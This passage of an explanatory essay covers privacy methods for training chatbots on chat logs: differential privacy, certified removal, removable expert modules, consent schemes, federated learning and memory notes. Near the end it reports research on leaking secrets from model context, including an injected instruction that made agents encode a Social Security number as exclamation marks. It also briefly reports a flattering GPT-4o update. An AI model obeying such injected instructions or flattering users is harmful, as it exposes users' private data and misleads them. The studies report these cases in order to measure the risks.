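$$\Pr[T(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[T(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The inequality means that no outcome may be much more likely with her chat than without it. For example, $S$ could be the set of all models that complete her phone number correctly. The number $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ is a tiny extra allowance. The inequality also holds with the two datasets swapped.

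At $\varepsilon = 1$, the probabilities can differ by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from $\delta$. If one in a million models trained without Mara's chat would complete her number, at most about 2.7 in a million models trained with it would. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor is about 3,000, so the limit rises to about three in a thousand.

What that means for an attacker depends on how easy the secret was to guess already. Liu and colleagues cite a limit for someone who would guess correctly with probability $p_0$ without the model. With the model, the probability is at most

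$$p_1 \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 1/p_0} + \delta.$$

The table applies this to Mara's number and to her relapse, assuming her sister already thinks a relapse is 30% likely. It leaves out $\delta$.

| Secret | Chance of a correct guess without the model | Limit at $\varepsilon = 1$ | Limit at $\varepsilon = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit phone number | 1 in 10 billion | 2.7 in 10 billion | 3 in 10 million |
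| Relapse | 30% | 54% | 99.9% |

So $\varepsilon = 8$ guarantees strong protection for the number but almost none for the relapse. Real attackers usually learn far less than these worst-case limits allow.

Unlike the unlearning methods in common use, differential privacy guarantees a limit that holds even against attacks nobody has invented yet. Rounding the weights, reading the internal values or training the model further can't get past the limit, because all of these start from weights that already satisfy it. But it only limits how much Mara's chat adds to an attacker's chances. If her sister's own observations make a relapse 90% likely, differential privacy does not lower that figure.

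### Clipping and noise

The standard method is *DP-SGD*, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It computes each text's gradient $g_i$ separately and shortens any that is longer than a limit $C$, which is called clipping. It then adds random noise to the sum before averaging over the $B$ texts:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

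The last term is noise drawn from a bell curve separately for each weight, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. Suppose $C = 1$ and Mara's unfamiliar digits give her chat a gradient of length 5. Clipping divides that gradient by 5, so her chat can move the weights no further than the limit that applies to every chat.

Google's VaultGemma, the largest open model trained privately from scratch when it came out in September 2025, used a $\sigma$ of about 0.61, so the noise in any one direction was typically about 61% as large as the most that one text could contribute. Each batch held about 518,000 texts. Patterns shared by thousands of texts add up to much more than the noise, which largely hides anything that only one text contains. An accounting method adds up the risk over all 100,000 training steps to give the final $\varepsilon$.

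### One message or one person

The guarantee covers whatever counts as one item in $D$. If that is a message, the guarantee is much weaker for someone who sent many, because changing $k$ items means applying the inequality $k$ times, which multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $k$. If Mara wrote about her relapse in forty messages, each with $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit for all of them together would be a factor of $e^{40}$, or about 200 million billion. A limit that high guarantees no meaningful protection, although the real leak would probably be much smaller.

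Chat data therefore needs *user-level* differential privacy, in which $D'$ replaces everything one person wrote. The program then clips the combined gradient of all Mara's chats instead of each chat's gradient. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's *VaultGemma* post, say this would be better where data maps clearly to users.

Such a mapping conflicts with Anthropic's practice of separating chats from user IDs, because clipping one person's total contribution requires knowing which chats are hers. A random label for each user would be enough for clipping, but it would keep each person's chats linked, which makes the person easier to recognise. User-level protection also doesn't cover the sister's chat about the relapse, because that chat belongs to another user. If both sisters' chats reveal the relapse, the limit for that secret is $2\varepsilon$.

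### What private training costs

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on a model with a billion weights, gives a differential privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. At $\varepsilon = 2$, including a sequence in training can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. Some documents appeared up to seven times in the training mixture, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate item, so the factor for a sequence with seven copies could reach $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million.

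The researchers gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and found no case in which it produced the next 50, even approximately. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced training text at a detectable rate. The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in per cent, with those of a non-private Google model of the same size and of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

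| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion weights) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google estimates that private pre-training sets models back roughly five years. No larger privately pre-trained model appears to have been released since VaultGemma. In June 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) still presented VaultGemma as proof that the method works at production scale.

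The steep fall on TriviaQA is expected, since a fact that few texts mention closely resembles a secret. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, taught GPT-2 invented facts of the form "the capital of X is Y". Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass over the data, for 15 passes. With $\varepsilon$ at 13 or below, it failed to learn even facts that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all.

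That would help protect Mara's number, but it would also make the model less likely to learn a local helpline's number. The training set was tiny, though, and noise does less damage in the huge batches that a large provider can use.

Privately trained models also tend to state falsehoods in place of facts they didn't learn. When Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics, an automatic checker found support for 39.5% of the statements by VaultGemma, which was privately trained, and 50.4% of those by Gemma 3.

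A provider could pre-train on public text and use DP-SGD only when fine-tuning on chats. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that this leaves the pre-training data unprotected, but that doesn't matter to Mara if her chat is used only for fine-tuning. Protection is also most useful at that stage, because membership inference works markedly better on fine-tuned models, as Du, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Privacy*.

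Ramesh and colleagues tried private fine-tuning on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The model lost little of what it already knew, but it failed to learn much of the new knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported statements on the science topics from 52.1% to 56.1%, while private fine-tuning with $\varepsilon = 16$ raised it only to 53.6%. This may not matter to a provider that wants its model to learn from chats how to reply kindly to someone who has relapsed, because a model trained with differential privacy can still learn patterns that appear in thousands of conversations.

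Of the four meanings of removal, differential privacy achieves approximate retraining equivalence, within a tolerance that the provider sets before training. It also makes a specific secret hard to recover, to the extent that $\varepsilon$ is small and the secret is hard to guess. The provider still has to delete the stored chat, and outsiders still have to trust that it ran the training as described.

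### Certified removal

*Certified removal* applies the same inequality to deletion. Let $U$ be a procedure that edits a trained model to remove the forget set $F$. The removal is certified if, for every set $S$ of models,

$$\Pr[U(T(D), D, F) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[T(D \setminus F) \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. The edited model must be nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without Mara's chat, so $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ play the part of the tolerance $\tau$ in approximate unlearning.

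The known proofs mostly cover simple models, such as linear and logistic regression, whose loss has a single lowest point. The edit is one step of Newton's method, which uses the slope and the curvature of the loss on the remaining data to jump towards the new lowest point:

$$\theta' = \theta - H^{-1}\nabla \ell_{D \setminus F}(\theta),$$

where $\nabla \ell_{D \setminus F}$ is the slope and $H$ the curvature. Take a model with a single weight that it sets to the average of its data. With the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the weight is 5. To remove the 9, the provider adds up the slopes from the other two numbers, $(5-2) + (5-4) = 4$, and divides by the curvature, 2. The weight moves from 5 to 3, which is the average of 2 and 4.

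The jump is exact in this example. In logistic regression it is slightly inaccurate, and random noise added during training hides the error. Errors build up with each request, so the provider eventually has to retrain.

None of this carries over to a whole language model. Its loss has no single lowest point, so nobody can bound the error of the jump, and for a billion weights $H$ would have a billion billion entries. The method can work for a small final layer on top of a frozen model that never trained on private data. For example, a provider could use it for a classifier that learns from chats to recognise people in distress.

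A language model trained with user-level differential privacy has a version of the same certificate without any editing, because it is already close to a model that never saw Mara's chats. But the guarantee weakens with each person who asks for removal. After forty requests, the limit on how much the model can differ from one that never saw any of those people's chats is $40\varepsilon$.

### Modules that a provider can drop

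Sharded training makes removal exact by using each text to train only one of several models. Newer designs confine each text's influence to one part of a single model.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute Ai2, uses a *mixture of experts*, a model whose layers each contain several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them for each token. The researchers first trained a model with 7 billion weights on public text. Each data owner then copies the expert from this public model and trains the copy on its own data, while the public expert and the attention layers, which all experts share, stay frozen. The owner adds the new expert and its row in the router to the shared model, and can later withdraw by having both deleted, without any retraining.

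Adding seven experts to the public model raised its average score over a wide range of tests from 42.4 to 52.4. When the expert trained on news articles was dropped, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks.

An expert can leak its training data while it is part of the model. Shi and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 mathematical documents by prompting with the first 32 tokens of each and sampling ten continuations. They recovered 0.1% from the public model, which had never seen the documents, 0.7% from FlexOlmo with the maths expert included, and 1.6% from an ordinary model trained on the maths data. For private data, they recommend training the expert with differential privacy.

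Removing an expert is equivalent to retraining without its owner's data, as long as that data did not influence the model's shared parts. An optional step to improve the router breaks this condition. An owner can pick out public texts that resemble its private ones, and the researchers then tune every expert's row in the router on the combined selection. After the owner leaves, the remaining rows still reflect its choice of texts. This influence is probably small, and skipping the step lowered the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3.

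The shared parts are a bigger problem after pre-training, when developers are most likely to use chats. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (*Train Separately, Merge Together*, 2026) found that freezing the shared layers badly weakened experts at this stage, because learning new behaviour requires changes to attention. So they let each expert's training change the shared layers, then averaged those layers. Their combined model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything. But if the provider deletes one expert, its influence on the averaged layers remains.

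The provider can remove that influence if it has kept each expert's version of the shared layers. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) points out that a simple average is reversible. Suppose three experts left a shared weight at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, so the merged value is 0.5. Removing the third gives $(3 \times 0.5 - 0.9)/2 = 0.3$, the average of the other two. Morrison and colleagues trained the router on examples from every expert's field, so the provider would also have to retrain it, which takes little computation.

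Some designs deliberately let data into the shared part. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that trains a core and several removable modules in one run. A virology batch always updates the virology module, and in the tests on real data it also updated the core half the time. Updating the core makes the model better at virology while the module is present. In models of up to 5 billion weights, removing a module came close to never having trained on the subject. But a model that has lost skill at a subject may still retain details from the texts. If training on Mara's number had updated the core, it could have left a trace there, so the provider would have to switch off core updates for private data.

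A provider also cannot get the same benefit by deleting experts from an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested six groups of experts that seemed to specialise, and only the group for Arabic was a clean module.

### One module per person

FlexOlmo's modules suit a newspaper or a hospital, which could have a module for its own data. Mara's chat would share a module with thousands of other people's chats, and the provider wouldn't drop the whole module for her. It could retrain the module without her chat, as in sharding.

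*Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026), from Microsoft, describes a system that gives each user their own folder of about 2 to 5 megabytes. The folder holds a small set of added weights, a preference for certain experts, and adjustments to the model's internal values that change its style. The system loads the folder when that user logs in, and the provider never trains the shared weights on anyone's chats. If Mara leaves, the provider deletes her folder. For a billion users, the folders would take up 2 to 5 petabytes, which a large company could afford.

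The researchers checked deletion by comparing word frequencies in the system's answers, with no folder loaded, against those in answers from a version that had never been personalised. Between 82% and 89% of the checks passed. Since no user data was left to find, the failures were presumably random variation between answers. An auditor who looked only at outputs would have wrongly accused the provider in more than one check in ten. The experiment had only four users, all invented, so it is a better test of the mechanism than of the quality of the personalisation.

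If the provider also deletes any backups of the folder, this design achieves silence, unrecoverability and retraining equivalence in the weights for one person at a time. The provider has to delete the stored chats separately. But Mara's folder improves only the replies she gets, whereas providers train on chats largely to improve the model for everybody. Schneider and colleagues suggest updating the shared weights from pooled data with differential privacy, but the provider would then still have to choose an $\varepsilon$.

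## What consent-based alternatives are there to training on chat logs?

Giving each user a separate folder keeps their chats out of the shared weights, but a provider still needs data to train those weights. It could use conversations from people who agreed to have them used for training, or look for substitutes that don't require anyone's transcripts.

### Is an opt-out switch consent?

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and consent must be explicit for health information such as Mara's relapse. Companies can avoid these conditions by relying on a legitimate interest, which obliges them to let people object. An opt-out switch can meet that obligation, but it can't establish consent because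 people who have never heard of the switch also leave it on.

Many people don't know that companies can train on their chatbot conversations. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week in mid-2024. Of these, 53.8% didn't know that companies could train on what they typed, and only 14.1% knew that they could opt out. In *Survey*, conducted two years later by the search company DuckDuckGo, 53% of 1,944 US adults didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default.

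Few people opt out of having their chats used for training. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) found that 7% of 211 UK users had done so. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 354 Americans who, like Mara, turn to chatbots for emotional support. Of those asked about the training opt-out, 14% had used it, while 46% of those asked about deleting a conversation had done so. People like Mara are therefore far more likely to clear their history than to keep their words out of training.

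These figures don't necessarily show that most people accept the training, since 58% of DuckDuckGo's respondents were uncomfortable with it. DuckDuckGo has an interest in that answer, however, because it promotes its own private chatbot service. noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) describes a Gallup poll of 1,000 German users of Meta's social networks. Almost 75% had heard that Meta planned to train on their data, and 7% wanted it to. noyb campaigns against the practice, but the poll suggests that many people know about the training without agreeing to it.

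Users who find the training switch may still not understand it. One participant in Kwesi and colleagues' study couldn't tell whether training would affect only their own chatbot or everyone's. In a small study of students, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), one participant said they would opt out but left training on after reading a description modelled on ChatGPT's.

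The opt-out switch isn't specific, because the same setting covers conversations about recipes and about relapses. Whether agreement is freely given depends on the service. ChatGPT users can opt out and keep using it. According to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a notice from Hamburg's data protection authority, people could object to Meta training on their Facebook and Instagram posts, but not on their conversations with its chatbot. Users also can't fully withdraw, because opting out covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*.

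### The providers' case for the default

OpenAI says that training on conversations helps it understand what users need and prefer. A stronger reason to train on them is that they contain problems nobody thought to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had looked good in tests before release, after users found that it made ChatGPT flatter them. However, OpenAI later said that one of the likely causes was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

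Providers can also argue that people who opt in are few and unusual. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories for pay. Of these, 72.5% were men and two-thirds were under 35. The project accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use.

A provider can correct a skew that it can measure by giving under-represented people more weight. The correction costs precision. If person $i$ gets weight $w_i$, the weighted sample is about as informative as an unweighted sample of size

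$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If half of all users were women, reweighting this sample of 21 women and 58 men to match would reduce its effective size from 79 people to about 62, a modest loss.

Reweighting donated chats can't correct a skew that nobody has measured. Suppose 1% of users confide an addiction, and these users are a tenth as likely as others to donate their chats. Among 10,000 donors, only about ten instead of 100 would have confided an addiction, and comparing the ages and sexes of donors with those of all users wouldn't reveal the gap.

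*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found little difference in ChatGPT use between people who agreed to donate more data and people who didn't. It compared 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT data and were then asked for their records from a paid-survey site. The 425 who agreed had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day, against 0.259 for the rest. But the comparison leaves out anyone who refused the original request for ChatGPT data, and a provider would worry about missing those people.

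Anthropic's history weakens the providers' case. Claude became one of the leading chatbots under the old opt-in policy that *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Opt-in rules may still slow improvement, since Anthropic presumably changed the policy because it expected to gain from the extra data.

### Donated and paid-for conversations

WildChat, which gave users free access in exchange for their chat logs, shows that opt-in collections can be large. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) counts 2,641,054 users in a later edition. But Mireshghallah and Li point out that many of them couldn't afford a paid service or lived where it was blocked, so the offer that attracted them also made their consent less free. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey of 300 US ChatGPT users, 82% rated chat data as sensitive or highly sensitive, and participants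 were unwilling to trade it for premium or personalised features, so people who already have access might not take WildChat's offer.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* used a more careful procedure. It recruited 300 paid participants, who used their GDPR right of access to get a copy of their data from OpenAI. The researchers explained the risks and asked for explicit consent. Participants were much better informed than people who had simply left a switch on, but they had to hand over all their conversation data. If Mara hadn't deleted her chat, she could have donated it months later without remembering it was there.

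People who write conversations specifically for training know what they are giving away, so no one's secret ends up in the data by accident. Paid crowd workers created the public dataset EmpatheticDialogues this way, by describing emotional situations to one another. At £5 a conversation, replacing the 939,000 examples that developers used to fine-tune OLMo 2 would cost about £4.7 million. A leading provider could afford that, but a sobriety app could not. Realism is a harder problem than cost, because someone paid to write about a relapse describes what they imagine a person would say. They may leave out the hesitation, the irrelevant detail and the phone number that make Mara's message hard to answer well.

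### Asking about one conversation at a time

A provider could ask at the end of each conversation whether it may train on it, and treat no answer as a refusal. Mara could then allow training on a chat about a recipe but not on the one about her relapse. ChatGPT comes closest to this with Temporary Chat, which OpenAI doesn't train on or use for memories. But Mara would have to choose it before she started typing, when she may not have known what she would disclose.

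If a provider asks for consent after every chat, people will probably start clicking whatever closes the prompt. It could instead ask about a small random sample of chats, which would also let it estimate what share of people refuse. The question would have to wait until the person had received help. Several of Kwesi and colleagues' participants objected to any extra step during distress, and one wrote that logging in "takes up a lot more energy when you're depressed".

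A stronger rule would exclude health and relationship chats from training unless the user opted in. The provider would need a classifier to find those chats. GPT-4's topic labels for WildChat were usually right, but that doesn't show how many sensitive chats it missed. The rule would also remove from training the conversations where a bad reply can do the most harm. Kwesi and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that more than a million people discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week.

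Besides respecting consent, leaving some emotional conversations out of training may help preserve a model's judgment about when to share private details. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 3,000 examples from EmpatheticDialogues. They then tested the models on 493 scenarios in which an assistant with access to private details had to judge whether to share them. Accuracy fell by 24.3% and 20.4% relative to its original value, while fine-tuning on maths problems had almost no effect.

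The most damaging examples tended to be conversations in which someone described their own feelings over several turns and the assistant affirmed them. Removing the worst 10% of examples reduced the falls to 14.9% and 11.1%. Crowd workers had written these conversations for a research collection, so consent to training doesn't prevent this kind of damage. The effect would probably be smaller for a provider that mixed a few thousand emotional chats into a much larger training set.

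### Synthetic conversations

A provider can also have a model write the conversations. If that model was never trained on private chats and receives only general instructions, such as "write a message from someone who has relapsed", its output can contain Mara's details only by coincidence. But someone has to think of each situation first, and generated text tends to be uniform, as GPT-4's early drafts of the fictional author profiles in TOFU were.

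A provider can make synthetic chats more realistic by showing real chats to the model that writes them, or by fine-tuning it on them, but real details can then carry over into the synthetic chats. Barbero and colleagues generated a million outputs from OLMo 2 that were in effect synthetic conversations, and many closely resembled particular training examples. A rewritten version of Mara's chat might change her name and city but keep her four years of sobriety, her relapse and the sister who doesn't know.

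Differential privacy can limit how much synthetic chats reveal about the real ones. If the provider uses it when fine-tuning the model that writes the synthetic chats, the guarantee also covers everything that model writes and any model trained on those texts, as long as nobody uses the real chats again. However, the added noise mostly hides rare details, which are part of what makes real chats worth studying.

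### Learning from totals

A provider that mainly wants to know where its chatbot fails may not need to train on transcripts. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, has a model summarise each conversation without identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model titles each group. Analysts see only groups that contain enough different people. Mara's chat might add one to the count for a group called "support during recovery from addiction". In 2025, researchers at Google proposed Urania, a similar system with a differential privacy guarantee. OpenAI publishes statistics on the topics people raise with ChatGPT, based on a sample of messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026.

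A provider can learn from totals that many people ask for help after a relapse, and ratings could show that they often dislike the answers. Neither includes the wording that the chatbot misunderstood, so the provider would have to fill that gap with paid or synthetic conversations. A system like Clio also has to process real chats before it can count them, so a provider that uses it still holds Mara's exact words for some time.

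### Training on the user's device

In *federated learning*, the chats stay on people's phones. Each phone downloads the model, trains it briefly on local data and sends back only the change in the weights. If phone $k$ trained on $n_k$ of the $n$ examples and computed the change $\Delta_k$, the server updates the shared model with

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k.$$

Google has improved word suggestions on its phone keyboard with federated learning, in which each phone trains the model on its own data and sends the server only the resulting changes to the model. Researchers have reconstructed training text from such changes, so a careful provider would also add noise and encrypt the changes so that the server could read only their sum.

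Federated learning would have protected users from a leak like DeepSeek's open database, since the company would have had no central store of chats for training. It doesn't stop the shared model from memorising Mara's number, because her chat still shifts the weights. A leading model is too large for a phone, so the phone could train only a small model or a small set of added weights. Engineers also couldn't read the chats to find out why an update went wrong.

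Running the whole chatbot on the user's device, with no training, keeps all chat data from the provider, but it also leaves the provider with no chats to learn from. Few people seem to want this yet. Among nine privacy controls, Kwesi and colleagues' participants were least willing to use a chatbot with this one. Many didn't understand it, and one who did worried that a chatbot without the cloud "wouldn't be so smart".

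### Memory outside the weights

A chatbot can adapt to Mara without training on her chats. ChatGPT's memory feature stores short notes about a user and adds them to the model's *context*, the text the model processes before it answers. Mara can list, correct and delete the notes. Once a note is no longer in the context, it can't influence an answer, so removing it doesn't require unlearning. But memory and training have separate settings, so a provider could still train on the chat that a deleted note came from.

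In practice, ChatGPT usually chooses what to store. Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 notes from 65 of their 80 participants and found that only 84, or 4%, followed an explicit request. They identified these requests by searching for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so they may have missed some with unusual wording, but probably too few to change the conclusion.

The researchers used GPT-4o to label the notes. It labeled 28% as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health. These shares are rough, because its labels matched the researchers' own only 74% of the time. Among participants with notes, 35% had health information stored. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT shouldn't store such information unless the user asks.

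Legal categories also miss much of what Mara would consider private. GPT-4o labeled 52% of the notes as recording something about a person's mind, such as a wish, a belief or a fear. One note described a user as lonely despite having friends and family. These labels were more reliable, matching the researchers' own 93% of the time.

Most notes were faithful to what people had written, but GPT-4o rated 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. After one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana. ChatGPT could similarly misread a novelist's question about relapse and note that the novelist had relapsed.

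The simplest leak needs no technical skill. Participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study worried about a "snoopy spouse", and about friends who might pick up their phone and ask the chatbot about them. Mara's sister could do the same.

Notes can also leak when the model refuses to reveal them. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) put a secret number in the context of eight commercial models and told them never to disclose it. They then made harmless requests, such as asking for lists of random numbers, and trained a small model to guess the secret from the answers. The small model guessed two-digit secrets correctly every time for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It guessed four-digit secrets correctly 82% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.01% for random guessing.

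The leak seems to come from the effort to hide the number. A model told to keep 47 secret tends to leave 47 out of its "random" lists. In 500 random two-digit numbers, any given number is missing only about 0.7% of the time, so the absence of 47 is a strong clue. Hu and colleagues exploited the same kind of avoidance to recover unlearned postcodes. With Claude Opus 4.6, a longer and more emphatic secrecy instruction raised the share of digits recovered correctly from 5% to 64%.

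This attack has limits that matter for Mara's phone number. The attacker has to know the secret's length, and the instructions have to single out the secret for protection. Open-ended requests leaked almost nothing. With eight-digit secrets, the attack got at most 41% of the digits right, mostly the leading ones, and Fairoze and colleagues didn't test ten-digit secrets. Two of the eight models leaked nothing measurable when the secret had four or more digits.

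The researchers also tested a case closer to the relapse. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections of 15 facts about one user, had it carry out routine tasks, and trained a classifier to guess from the replies whether a particular fact had been in the context. The classifier flagged 63.8% of the facts that were present and about 32% of those that were absent, a difference (called the *advantage*) of 0.319. A judge model that looked only for facts mentioned in the replies had an advantage of 0.058.

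Suppose Mara's sister already thinks a relapse is 30% likely, and the classifier flags it. If the same error rates applied, her estimate should rise to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.638}{0.3 \times 0.638 + 0.7 \times 0.319} \approx 46\%.$$

That is a real loss of privacy but far from proof, because the test used only one user's profile and the classifier may have learned patterns that don't apply to anyone else.

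Assistants that handle messages are at greater risk. Fairoze and colleagues built a personal agent whose files contained a US Social Security number, then sent it instructions to encode each digit as a number of exclamation marks. They recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although neither model disclosed the number when asked directly. If Mara's assistant answered her email, anyone who could write to her could try this.

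A provider's training choices can weaken the protection of these notes. Goel, Emde and colleagues fine-tuned six models to act as helpful office assistants that used whatever private information seemed relevant without asking permission. Accuracy fell by an average of 70.2% of its original value on a test of whether to share private details, and by 15% on a test of whether models kept remembered facts out of unrelated conversations. For otherwise similar assistants that asked for permission, accuracy fell by less than 1.5%. Scores on a standard safety test barely changed in the models trained on emotional and customer-service dialogues, so a provider could miss the damage.

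Loading only the notes a task requires would reduce all these leaks, since a note that isn't in the context can't shape the reply. Dash and colleagues instead trained models to reword a question before the user sends it. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for quitting strategies, with no mention of who needs them. That protects the user but makes a personal reply less likely, and a personal reply may be why Mara wrote.

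Even with these weaknesses, memory limits exposure better than training does. To exploit a note about Mara, someone has to reach her account or an assistant that acts for her, whereas any user of the model could potentially extract a detail from the shared weights.

### The people who never agreed

Mara mentions in her chat that her sister doesn't know. Her sister never agreed to be mentioned, and Mara can't consent for her. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) notes that users may reveal details about friends and relatives without those people's knowledge.

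The sister's own chat about Mara's drinking could hurt Mara more, and Mara's privacy settings don't affect it. The Hamburg authority describes the same gap for Meta's training. An objection doesn't cover photos of the objector on other people's accounts, so the objector has to ask those people to object too, or request that the photos be deleted. Mara couldn't do either, because she wouldn't know her sister's chat existed.

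Excluding relationship chats by default would catch many such conversations, including her sister's. Paid contributors can invent the other people in their stories. Both measures reduce how often a provider trains on bystanders' lives without asking them, though neither gives bystanders a say. Both also leave the model with less practice on questions about family and friends, which are among the topics people most want to discuss.

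### Consent withdrawn after training

Malki and colleagues found that many users believed a company could make a model unlearn their data after training. Someone who agrees to training on that basis hasn't given informed consent. In fact, an objection affects only future training, as the Hamburg authority tells Meta's users. Any other effect of changing one's mind depends on the scheme.

| Scheme | What the provider can still delete or stop | What remains |
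|---|---|---|
| Donated or paid-for conversations | Its own copy of the logs | Copies that others downloaded, if it published the logs; models already trained on them |
| Asking about each conversation | The conversation | Models already trained on it |
| Synthetic conversations based on real ones | The real chats, and synthetic ones it can trace to them | Untraced rewritings, and models trained on any of them |
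| Totals | The stored chat | Published figures that reveal little about one person |
| Federated learning | Further updates from that person's phone | The effect of earlier updates on the shared weights |
| Memory notes | The notes | Whatever earlier replies disclosed |

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier training unlawful. Whether a company must also change the finished model depends partly on whether its weights contain personal data, which is unsettled. The change would be easier if the company had kept the person's data in a separable module.

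A waiting period would be simpler. If the provider held every chat for 30 days before training on it, Mara's deletion after a week would take effect before any model was trained on her words. This wouldn't help someone who changed their mind a year later, so an honest consent form would have to say that withdrawal covers only future models, unless the provider can show that its unlearning method works.
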